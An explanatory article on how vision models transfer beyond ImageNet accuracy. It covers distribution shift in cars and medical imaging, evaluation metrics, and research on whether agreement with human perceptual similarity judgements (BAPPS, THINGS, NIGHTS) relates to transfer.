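# How well vision models generalise beyond classification accuracy, and how to test transfer in vehicles and medical imaging

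## What vision models learn and what their test scores measure

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns a description of it, such as the name of the main object or the position of every pedestrian. Nearly all current vision models are neural networks, which compute their output through many steps of simple arithmetic. The numbers that control these steps, called weights, come from training on example images rather than from a programmer's rules. For more than a decade, researchers have ranked vision models mainly by classification accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Carmakers and hospitals now build on the same networks, and they need to know whether a model will keep working on streets and scanners that its developers never tried, which the ranking was never meant to measure.

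### From pixels to a label

Suppose a vision model is given a photograph of a dog. Software first brings the photograph to a standard size. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses a typical procedure, which scales the image to 256 pixels and keeps the central square of 224 by 224. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network receives about 150,000 numbers. How the network processes them depends on its design. Meta's DINOv3 family of networks, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues presented in *DINOv3* (2025), includes a large model that cuts such a square into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model then recalculates the lists in rounds called layers, updating each patch's list using the others. Early layers mostly pick up edges and colours, and later ones respond to parts and whole objects. The final output is a summary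 of the image 4,096 numbers long, called the image's representation (many papers say "features").

In the last step, the network calculates a score for each possible class by multiplying the 4,096 numbers in the representation by that class's weights and adding up the products. A standard formula converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, and the network picks the class with the highest value. This step can only use information already in the representation. If a dog on a beach and a seal on a beach have almost the same representation, no set of weights will separate them reliably.

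Researchers can study a representation without asking for labels by measuring how far apart it places two images. Psychologists have long collected people's judgements of how alike two things are, and *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of comparing such judgements with distances in a network's representation. One such measure, the Perceptual Score, is how often a network agrees with people about which of two altered versions of an image is closer to the original.

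### Pretraining, probes and the ImageNet score

Most organisations start each new job with a network that has already been through pretraining, a long general training run. The training signal can come from human labels, from the captions of web images, or from the images alone, for example when the network has to fill in hidden patches. Training on images alone is called self-supervised, and DINOv3 was trained this way. The pretrained network without its final scoring step is called the backbone.

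A linear probe is the simplest way to put a backbone to a new use. It freezes the backbone's weights and trains only a new scoring step on top, so it tests what the representation already contains in readily usable form. Fine-tuning also trains the backbone on the new data, and can repair a representation that lacked something. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine qualities across 326 models. Self-supervised backbones did worse than conventional label-trained networks on most of the nine when used with linear probes, but better on most when fully fine-tuned. A claim that one backbone is better than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced the scores.

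The best-known benchmark for vision models is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its 50,000 validation photographs serve in practice as the test set, and a model's accuracy is the share of them for which its top-scoring class matches the official label. By 2025 the leading scores were close together. Siméoni and colleagues report 88.4% for a linear probe on DINOv3 and a little over 89% for its best rivals, and they describe the field as having reached a plateau. Models with the same ImageNet accuracy can still perform differently on other photographs. Two rivals in the same comparison, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP, both reach 87.9% on ImageNet, but AIMv2 scores 74.5% and EVA-CLIP 81.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that researchers picked because classifiers tended to get them wrong.

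Accuracy also treats every mistake as equal. Confusing two breeds of terrier lowers the score as much as confusing a school bus with an ostrich, and a wrong answer counts the same whether the model's confidence was high or low. Hesse and colleagues therefore examined eight other properties, including how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right and how often its answer depends on the background instead of the object. They caution that each of these tests is only a proxy.

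### Two meanings of transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for two different achievements, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Task transfer means reusing a representation for a purpose it was not trained for. In driving, Siméoni and colleagues attached a depth estimator to the frozen DINOv3 backbone, which had not been trained to judge distance, and tested it on KITTI, a dataset of German street scenes filmed from a car. In radiology, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports training an add-on network of about 2.1 million weights to classify chest X-rays while the backbone's 7 billion weights stayed fixed.

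In transfer to new conditions, the task stays the same but the circumstances change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car designed for US roads and imported into the UK, where the other vehicles, the weather and the road layout differ. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a hypothetical prostate-cancer model trained on scans, mostly of younger men, from a high-resolution 3-tesla research machine and then given to clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla scanners.

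Adapting well to a new task is weak evidence that a model will work on data from a new source, and vice versa. A backbone may adapt very well to chest X-rays from one hospital, but the resulting model may still fail at another. Some tests involve both kinds of transfer, which makes their results harder to interpret. In the KITTI example, the depth estimator was trained only on computer-generated scenes and tested on real ones.

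### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and data from a different source are out-of-distribution. Kinds of shift can be distinguished using three quantities, defined for an image x with correct label y: P(x) is how common each sort of image is, P(y) is how common each label is, and P(y|x) is the chance that a given label is correct for a given image.

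The mildest case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), does not. For example, a model trained on daytime images may be used at night, when pedestrians look different but keep the same label. Castro and colleagues find it useful in medicine to separate a change of patients, which alters the anatomy itself, from a change of scanner, which alters only the image. They argue that a good enough model should in principle still work after a change of patients if its training data covered the new range, but there is no guarantee for types of patient absent from training.

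Classes can also become more or less frequent. Here P(y) changes while P(x|y), the look of each class, does not. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* names disease frequency as the most obvious difference between clinical sites, and the gaps can be enormous. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, from iCAD. If developers know the new frequencies, they can correct for them by giving each training example a weight equal to its class's new frequency divided by the old one. The correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. That may be optimistic, since what really varies from place to place is the frequency of a disease's causes, and a different mix of causes could well produce different-looking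 scans. (Terms vary here. Many authors call a change in frequencies "label shift", but Hodge and colleagues illustrate that term with the arrival of an entirely new class.)

A harder problem arises when the labels change meaning, so that P(y|x) changes. Two hospitals may grade the same scan on different scales, or one may use senior radiologists as annotators and the other trainees. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes this case from the earlier shifts, which often allow partial correction because something in the way the data arise stays fixed, whereas here the learned link between image and answer no longer holds. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution short of recalibrating the labels or annotating again. A poor test score at a new site may therefore reflect the labels there rather than the model.

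The last kind is shortcuts, or spurious correlations, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) treats as a separate category. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model trained on images in which nearly every cow stands on grass. The model uses grass to predict "cow" and fails when the cow is on a beach. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that technicians place on the scan, and combining that with each hospital's pneumonia rate gave decent predictions with little information from the lungs. Stanford HAI's *Better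 Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a more dangerous case. A model for detecting collapsed lung relied on the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis, so it would tend to miss patients who had not yet been treated.

Moving a model to a new place usually brings several of these changes at once. In the prostate example, both the scanner and the patients' ages change. Castro and colleagues point out that this combination can create a new shortcut, where the model uses image quality to predict cancer risk.

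### Boxes, distances and suspicion scores

Cars and clinics usually need more than a single class label. The perception module, which turns sensor data or scans into something the rest of the system can use, may return boxes around objects, outlines, distances or a score for how suspicious a scan looks. Unlike a class label, these outputs can be partly right. For example, a box around a pedestrian can be a little too far to the left.

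*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) describes the usual measures. The basic measure for boxes is overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of 0.5, a common cut-off for counting the object as found.

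Average precision uses a cut-off on overlap to decide which boxes are right. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and accepting less confident boxes raises recall, the share of real objects found, but tends to lower precision, the share of boxes that are right. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and papers usually report the mean over all classes. The detector that Siméoni and colleagues built on DINOv3 scores 65.6 out of 100 on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, averaged over ten overlap cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95. This score is not the percentage of objects found.

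Outlines are scored by a similar overlap, measured pixel by pixel, which can mislead. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) shows a case where a program that finds only one of three structures gets a higher overlap score than one that finds all three. The usual measure for distances is the average error as a fraction of the true distance. DINOv3's error on KITTI is 7.3%, but in a set-up that ignores errors of overall scale, and a car needs the correct scale to brake safely.

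Medical modules often return a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the threshold above which a scan counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the module flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A lower threshold catches more disease but usually causes more false alarms. The area under the ROC curve summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

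A model can become less useful in a new setting even if its test results stay the same. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a new scanner halved every score, but a hospital that kept its old threshold would miss many patients. Sensitivity and specificity can also stay the same while the share of correct alarms falls, because that share depends on how common the disease is. If a model had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 89% of its alarms would be right with the share of malignant cases in the Duke test data, and about 76% with the share in Emory's. In a screening population where one person in 200 has cancer, about 4% would be right. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends using several complementary measures chosen for the medical problem, which seems sensible.

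### Why the developer's test set is not enough

An assurance body judges whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. It may be a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration, a vehicle approval authority, an independent laboratory, or a notified body, an organisation that an EU government designates to check products such as medical devices. The main document it reviews is often an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The argument holds only within stated limits. For a driving system, these are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light that engineers designed it for. For a medical device, they are the intended use, meaning the patients, equipment and clinical purpose that the authorisation covers. Hodge and colleagues add that independent testers should verify the model before deployment,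 and that the assurance case needs maintaining for as long as the system runs.

Developers usually test a model on a random slice of the data they collected for training. A good score shows that the model has not merely memorised its examples, but the slice shares every peculiarity of the collection. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network that distinguishes stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned location. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all pass the first test, so no number of test images from the same source can show which rule a network has learned.

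Selection can also make a dataset unrepresentative. Castro and colleagues note that doctors biopsy a skin lesion only if it already looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels has too few of the ordinary moles that a model would be shown in general use. They also warn that reusing the same test set during development will produce unrealistic scores. Some of the differences that matter may not appear in the records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found considerable drops in performance for patients with other illnesses and for lower-quality images, two attributes that clinical validation may not routinely check.

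Models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too, a pattern researchers call accuracy on the line. But even where this pattern holds, a ranking of models does not establish that the best one is good enough for a particular hospital or city. Average accuracy does not establish this either, because it can hide differences between sites. If a model is right on 95% of 900 scans from one hospital and 60% of 100 scans from another, its pooled accuracy is 91.5%, which does not match its accuracy at either hospital. An assurance body trying to predict the model's accuracy at a third hospital would have 1,000 scans but data from only two hospitals.

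## Classification accuracy and human judgements of image similarity

Among early vision networks, the better classifiers agreed more with people about how similar images are, but the relationship reversed among later networks, at least for small changes in an image's appearance. This agreement may matter for transfer because people can recognise a street in fog or a friend in a bad photograph, and a network that judges similarity as they do could also cope with new conditions.

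### The BAPPS test and the Perceptual Score

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built the dataset behind much of this research. BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity) consists of colour patches, 64 by 64 pixels, cut from photographs. The researchers made two altered copies of each original patch and asked people online which copy was closer to the original. Some alterations are distortions such as blur, noise, colour shifts, slight warping and JPEG compression. Others are flaws that image-processing programs introduce when they enlarge a picture, colour it or remove motion blur. People took about three seconds over each choice, and in the test portion five people judged each set of three patches.

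Zhang and colleagues kept the patches small so that people would judge appearance rather than content. People could still choose which kind of similarity to judge, so the team ran a second test in which people saw two patches in quick succession and reported whether they were the same. Networks that did well on one test also did well on the other (correlation 0.93).

A network's choice comes from distances in its representation, here taken from several layers rather than only the last. Each layer l holds a grid of Nₗ positions, with a list of numbers at each position. Software first scales every list to length 1. The distance between the original x and a copy x₁ is then

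d(x, x₁) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σᵢ ‖fₗᵢ(x) − fₗᵢ(x₁)‖²

where fₗᵢ(x) is the scaled list at position i of layer l. In words, the software subtracts the two lists at each position, squares the differences and adds them up, averages over positions, and then sums over layers. Because every list has length 1, each squared difference equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists. The distance therefore depends on the pattern of activity at each position and ignores its overall strength.

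Suppose four of the five raters (80%) choose copy 1. If the network's distance is 0.3 to copy 1 and 0.5 to copy 2, the network matches the majority and scores 0.8 for the triplet. If the distances are reversed, it scores 0.2. A tie scores 0.5. The Perceptual Score is the average over all triplets, multiplied by 100.

The useful range of this scale is narrow. Guessing gives 50, and even an ideal network cannot reach 100 because the raters disagree. On the triplet above, no network can score more than 0.8. A person who picks copy 1 with probability 0.8 would have an expected score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Averaged over the dataset, this expected human score is 73.9. It represents a typical rater, so a network that always matched the majority would beat it, although many papers treat it as a ceiling.

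Comparing patches pixel by pixel scored 63.2 for agreement with human judgements, and a network with random weights scored 64.3. Three networks trained on ImageNet scored between 67.0 and 68.9, and the highest of them was AlexNet, from 2012. The best network trained without labels scored 68.4. Among networks of similar design, those that classified objects more accurately also tended to agree more with people (correlation 0.64). Zhang and colleagues concluded that features that are good for classification are also good for predicting human judgements of similarity.

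### The inverted U

*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the much more accurate classifiers developed since AlexNet also agree more with people about image similarity. The team compared 722 networks. Some were ResNets and EfficientNets, which pass small filters across the image, and others were vision transformers, which divide it into patches as DINOv3 does. Because networks trained on large images classify tiny ones poorly, the team trained them all on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the size of the BAPPS patches. The networks' accuracy figures are therefore lower than those usually reported.

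ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, reached an accuracy of 52.0% and a Perceptual Score of 68.5. EfficientNet-B5 was much more accurate, at 66.3%, but its score was lower, at 67.2. Every modern network with standard settings scored below AlexNet's 68.9. When Kumar and colleagues made the ResNets shallower, the score rose to 69.1 at six layers, but with fewer layers both score and accuracy fell. As accuracy increases, the score therefore rises to a peak and then falls. Past the peak, the correlation between the two is −0.84. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200 have about the same score, though their accuracies differ by 45 percentage points.

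The same curve appears within a single training run. ResNet-50 had its best score, 69.7, after a few epochs (passes through the training images), when ResNets classify only 15 to 25% of photographs correctly. Vision transformers peaked later and lower, at 68.4. The ResNets' accuracy rises in sudden steps and their Perceptual Score falls in matching steps, which strongly suggests that the two are related.

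Narrower networks also had higher similarity scores. So did networks trained with an unusually strong or weak penalty on large weights, while the standard penalty gave the best accuracy and the worst score. But changes that lowered accuracy did not always raise the score. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and label smoothing, which assigns some probability to incorrect labels during training, lowered both.

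These effects are consistent but small. EfficientNet-B5 scores 1.3 points below ResNet-18, on a scale where 9.6 points separate an untrained network from a typical person. Its similarity scores still match human judgements much better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does.

The low-resolution training is a more serious limitation, because networks in cars and hospitals work on larger images. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks at 224 by 224 pixels and above, enlarging the BAPPS patches to fit. The inverted U remained, but all the scores were lower, and the best was 67.6. On TID2013, an older dataset of distorted photographs at 384 by 512 pixels, they again found that shallow and briefly trained networks agreed best with human ratings. The inverted U therefore does not depend on tiny images, but the position of its peak, at 20 to 40% accuracy, may well depend on image size, so it is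 not a reliable target for a practical system.

### Explanations that Kumar and colleagues tested

The distance formula might be at fault, because it compares the patches position by position, so shifting a patch slightly can produce a large distance even if people hardly notice. Kumar and colleagues tried two alternatives that ignore position. One averages each layer's activity over the whole patch, and the other compares which features tend to occur together. Both raised the scores, but the inverted U remained. A briefly trained ResNet-6 reached 70.2, as good as the best networks that Zhang and colleagues had trained directly on human judgements.

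Another possible explanation is that good classifiers become insensitive to distortion. If a network has learned to produce the same output for a dog whether or not the image is blurred, its outputs may not show which of two copies is more blurred. The team tested this on triplets where all raters agreed, measuring how much farther from the original the network placed the rejected copy than the chosen one. This margin stayed fairly constant as ResNet-200 trained for longer and its score fell, whereas it should have shrunk if insensitivity were the cause. Across networks, too, a larger margin did not go with a higher score.

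I would not rule out this explanation, because many triplets have small margins, and the average margin can hide changes in those.

 

Kumar and colleagues' own results also give it some support. When they added random noise to the training images, which teaches a network to ignore noise, the network's scores on the artificially distorted patches fell sharply.

When four stages of each ResNet were scored separately, the third stage scored highest at every network depth, but deeper networks did worse even at that stage. This suggests that their lower scores are not simply due to other layers masking human-like information that survives in one layer.

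ImageNet's fine-grained classes are another possible cause. Günther, Marelli and Petilli (2023), in *The challenge of representation learning*, favour this explanation, though they call it speculation. They compared 26 networks with human data on whole photographs, including similarity ratings for 3,000 pairs and the time people needed to tell two images apart. GoogLeNet, a 2015 network with 66.3% accuracy, matched the human data best overall, and more accurate networks brought no improvement. Günther and colleagues suggest that because accuracy treats every mistake as equal, training may favour small details over the overall shape that people go by. Kumar and colleagues had earlier trained networks on random subsets of 50 to 900 classes. With fewer classes, the gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 narrowed, but ResNet-6 stayed ahead. Fine-grained classes therefore cannot be the whole cause,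 though they may be part of it.

The team also measured entropy, or how evenly activity spreads across a layer. Researchers studying how to copy artistic styles had blamed ResNets' skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, for concentrating activity in a few places. Removing the skip connections raised the entropy but did not improve the scores. Across networks of different depths, entropy and score were almost unrelated.

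Finally, Kumar and colleagues tested whether more accurate networks depend more on fine detail, which many distortions disrupt. They filtered the fine detail out of test images and found that the more accurate networks depended on it less than ResNet-6 and the briefly trained ResNet-200, which both match human similarity judgements well. The cause of the inverted U remains unknown.

### Vision transformers and TID2013

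Later work has narrowed down which training choices matter. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested vision transformers from a public collection of more than 50,000, trained with many combinations of settings. They used TID2013, a dataset of 3,000 distorted images made by applying 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths to 25 photographs, with human ratings of the results. For each distorted image, they measured the distance between the network's outputs for the original and distorted versions, then checked whether these distances ranked the images as people did.

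Larger networks matched human judgements of image similarity less closely. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference if the total number shown, counting repeats, stayed the same, but showing the same images more often reduced the match. Stronger regularisation (techniques such as dropout that discourage memorisation) and stronger augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image) also reduced it. Most of these choices normally improve a classifier.

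The result for augmentation fits the idea that networks agree less with human judgements when they are trained to ignore alterations to images. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues attribute the effect of repetition to overfitting, where a network learns its training examples too closely. This explanation is doubtful in general, because in Kumar and colleagues' experiments the Perceptual Score peaked very early, while accuracy on unseen photographs was still rising. TID2013 has only 25 original photographs, so it is a narrow basis for conclusions about human vision.

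### Generative and discriminative training

All of these classifiers use discriminative training, in which a network learns P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. In generative training, a network learns P(x), the probability of the image itself. Some researchers have suspected that generative training produces more human-like vision, partly because Imagen, Google's image generator, made unusually human-like mistakes when they used it as a classifier.

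*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for Imagen's human-like errors. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. The study blurred the test images for a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, without changing its weights. It then measured error consistency, the degree to which the model and people fail on the same images beyond chance. Blurring raised CLIP's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.31 for Imagen. The most effective blur left roughly as much detail as people can see in 200 milliseconds, which is how long participants saw each image.

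A fair comparison therefore has to hold everything but the training objective fixed. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, did this with a type of network that can learn both objectives at once. The usual formula turns its class scores into P(y|x), while adding up the exponentials of those scores gives a quantity proportional to P(x). The training objective is

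α × (generative term) + (1 − α) × (discriminative term)

with the generative term rescaled so that neither swamps the other. At α = 0 the network only learns to classify, and at α = 1 it only learns which images are probable.

The best agreement with people always came between the extremes. On BAPPS the best value of α was 0.6, and for judging how glossy a surface looks it was 0.5. For reproducing people's disagreements over ambiguous pictures it was 0.8, and for relying on the same parts of an image as people do it was 0.3. (The human score of 83% that Chang Ortega and colleagues quote for BAPPS covers only the artificial distortions.)

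A network at α = 1 has never learned to assign labels, so it is bound to do badly on tests that require them, and the team left it out of one such analysis for that reason. BAPPS is more informative because it needs no labels. Its results suggest that training only on classification discards information about an image's appearance that people use, and that some generative training preserves it. This could also help explain the inverted U, but the experiment did not test why longer training lowers the score.

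### Appearance and meaning

Judging which patch is more distorted is a low-level task. Judging whether a surface is glossy, or which marks belong together, is usually called mid-level. People also make semantic judgements, which concern what things are. For example, they may group a violin with a drum, although the two look different. The evidence for semantic judgements does not show an inverted U.

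*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million responses to an odd-one-out task with images from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Each participant saw three objects and picked the one least like the others. The choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree on sets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, so the highest attainable accuracy is about 67%. Guessing gives 33%. To get a network's answer, the researchers find the two images whose representations point in the most similar directions and take the remaining image as the odd one out.

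Networks' agreement with human judgements of image similarity was almost unrelated to their ImageNet accuracy (correlation 0.10). Agreement varied substantially between networks of the same design trained with different objectives. It was similar across designs trained with the same objective, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied widely. The number of weights made no difference.

The training objective affects how closely self-supervised networks match human judgements of similarity. Many of these networks learn to give two altered views of the same photograph similar representations. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 also learn to give different photographs dissimilar representations. They agreed with people more than three networks trained without this step, although those three had higher ImageNet accuracy.

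Training data also mattered. After the researchers fitted a simple linear adjustment to human responses, networks trained on captioned web images, or on labelled collections much larger than ImageNet, did best, at 60 to 61.5%. But results were similar for captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone will close the gap. The networks represented animals and food well, and sports equipment and royal objects poorly. Two other datasets, in which people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, gave similar results overall.

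Muttenthaler and colleagues note that intermediate layers of small networks best match people's judgements of distorted images, whereas the final layers best match their choices on the odd-one-out task. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) argues that the odd-one-out task also affects how networks rank, because it encourages people to judge by meaning, which favours networks trained with labels or captions.

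The ability to recognise objects may matter little for matching low-level human vision. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether matching human judgements on BAPPS requires a deep network, and proposes a measure based on linear prediction. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) compares large pretrained networks with human contrast vision. Some networks match people well on clearly visible patterns but poorly on barely visible ones, and how closely they match people appears unrelated to how well they perform higher-level tasks.

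### More accurate but less human-like

How human-like a network appears depends on the test, so a claim that accurate networks are "less human-like" needs to specify which test was used. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on four tasks, including picking the odd colour out and naming objects from their silhouettes. The models' rankings on different tasks agreed only weakly, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.62. Among the networks that only encode images, DINOv2 was the most human-like on the colour task but middling on the odd-one-out task with objects, where CLIP led.

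On silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four of those shared people's errors as much as people share one another's. Part of this gap may be arithmetic. Error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two parties "agree" on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose people are right on 75% of images and a model on 95%. By chance they would agree on 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% of images. They can agree on 80% at most, because the model is right on at least 20% of images that people get wrong. The highest possible κ is then 0.075/0.275, or about 0.27, however human-like the model's few errors are.

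Wolff and colleagues point out this limit, while Athreya and Malladi deny that their result is an artefact of measurement. A good point in Athreya and Malladi's favour is that several models were as accurate as the four leaders but shared fewer errors with people. The four were all recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, so high accuracy does not rule out human-like errors. The exact count of four is uncertain because there were only 80 silhouettes.

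How closely models' errors match people's also depends on how difficult the images are. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) grades distorted images by how hard people find them. Vision transformers' errors were more human-like than those of filter-based networks on mildly unusual images, but less human-like on very unusual ones.

Studies also disagree about whether more accurate networks are more similar to brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports that, among 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones were less similar to activity in monkeys' visual cortex (correlation −0.70). Earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite found that similarity to brain activity increased with accuracy, though the relationship was weaker among the most accurate networks.

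A network's agreement with people on TID2013 can fall while its performance on noisy images improves. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites et al., 2025) followed one CLIP network through 65 epochs of training. Its agreement with people on TID2013 peaked early and then declined. As training continued, noise reduced its accuracy less, and it relied less on texture and more on shape, as people do. This was a single training run, and any two quantities that drift steadily over time will correlate, so the result does not establish that losing agreement makes a network robust.

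A high score would not show that a model is safe either. Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that a human-like model may reproduce human errors and biases. A program that reads mammograms is most useful when it catches a cancer the radiologist would have missed.

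## Whether agreement with human perception improves transfer

Further training on human similarity judgements can help a network transfer better, though the gains depend on the kind of judgement, the network and the task. There is much less evidence that networks which already agree with people transfer better than other networks.

Comparing existing networks can only show whether agreement with human perception correlates with transfer, not whether it improves transfer. A network trained on more varied photographs may agree more with people and also cope better with new places, even if the agreement contributes nothing. Training one network to agree more with people, and measuring its transfer before and after, comes closer to showing cause and effect. This test needs controls, because the extra training also exposes the network to new images.

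### Fine-tuning on NIGHTS

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, ran such an intervention on six backbones, including DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP. They used NIGHTS, a dataset of about 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. As in BAPPS, people chose which of two variations looked more like a reference image. The images in a triplet show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour, shape or number of objects. The judgements are therefore mid-level, between those in BAPPS, which compare blurred and noisy patches, and those in THINGS, which compare unrelated objects. Each triplet in NIGHTS was judged by six to ten raters, and the dataset includes only those on which all raters agreed.

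The network turns each image x into a representation f(x), and the distance between two images is the cosine distance

d(x, x₀) = 1 − f(x)·f(x₀) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x₀)‖)

which, like the BAPPS distance, grows with the angle between the representations. Training then minimises a hinge loss with a margin of 0.05:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (distance to rejected image − distance to chosen image))

Suppose the rejected image is at distance 0.30 from the reference and the chosen one at 0.28. The gap is 0.02, so the loss is 0.03, and training adjusts the network to widen the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

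Sundaram and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small learned correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, a typical size in these networks, their setting has about 25,000 adjustable numbers instead of 590,000. They trained on 13,900 of the triplets.

Segmentation (outlining objects) and depth estimation need information about each part of an image, whereas the NIGHTS judgements concern whole images. For these two tasks, the team averaged all the patch representations, joined the average to the whole-image summary, and applied the same loss to the combined vector. They then froze the backbone and trained a single linear layer for each task.

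The table counts how many of the reported scores improved after the fine-tuning.

| Test | Scores that improved |
|---|---|
| Segmentation, five datasets | 16 of 20 |
| Depth estimation, three set-ups | 27 of 36 |
| Counting objects, three datasets | 35 of 36 |
| Matching a garment to shop photographs | 18 of 18 |
| Classifying natural images, seven datasets | 7 of 42 |
| Judging the distance to a vehicle (KITTI) | 1 of 6 |
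| Detecting cancer in tissue images (Camelyon) | 2 of 6 |

These counts make the evidence look larger than it is, because several scores often describe the same predictions. The 36 depth scores, for example, come from two backbones in three set-ups, with six error measures each.

The results for segmentation and depth also depend heavily on the backbone. DINO improved on all 10 segmentation scores and 17 of 18 depth scores, while DINOv2 improved on only 6 segmentation scores and 10 depth scores. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, DINOv2's overlap score fell from 0.686 to 0.635. Sundaram and colleagues point out that DINOv2's developers drew on this dataset and several others to assemble its pretraining data, so fine-tuning may have moved the network away from images it already handled well. That can only be part of the explanation, because all six of DINOv2's depth scores improved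 on SUN-RGBD, a set of indoor scenes that was also among those datasets.

Only one of these set-ups clearly tests transfer to new conditions. The team trained a depth estimator on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, and tested it on a different dataset, 4D Light Field. DINO improved on all six error measures. DINOv2 improved on three, but its root-mean-square error rose from 3.46 to 3.72.

For driving, the effects were very small or negative. On Cityscapes street scenes, the overlap score rose by about one point for DINO and fell by slightly less for DINOv2. On KITTI, accuracy in judging the distance to a vehicle fell for five of the six backbones, in one case from 76.9% to 63.6%.

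The losses on natural images were often several points. DINOv2's accuracy at identifying cat and dog breeds fell from 95.9% to 89.7%. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on NIGHTS hurts fine-grained tasks because images that look alike to people may belong to different classes. This would be a serious problem in medicine, where a small mark can distinguish a diseased scan from a healthy one.

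### Which judgements helped, and what happened on medical images

To test whether any human judgements would help, the team repeated the fine-tuning with the same number of triplets from three sources other than NIGHTS. NIGHTS still helped most on counting, garment matching, segmentation and depth. BAPPS made little difference to counting and garment matching, and THINGS made both worse. Triplets built from ImageNet labels, with two images from one class and a third from another, also had little effect. The gains therefore depended on which human judgements were used, rather than on agreement with people in general.

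The NIGHTS images themselves may explain part of the gain. Many triplets vary the number of objects, which Sundaram and colleagues think may be why counting improved. They argue that exposure to generated images did not cause the changes, because SynCLR, a backbone already pretrained on generated images, changed in similar ways. A stricter control would keep the NIGHTS images but take the choices from another network instead of from people. Garment matching improved quickly, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above its starting level.

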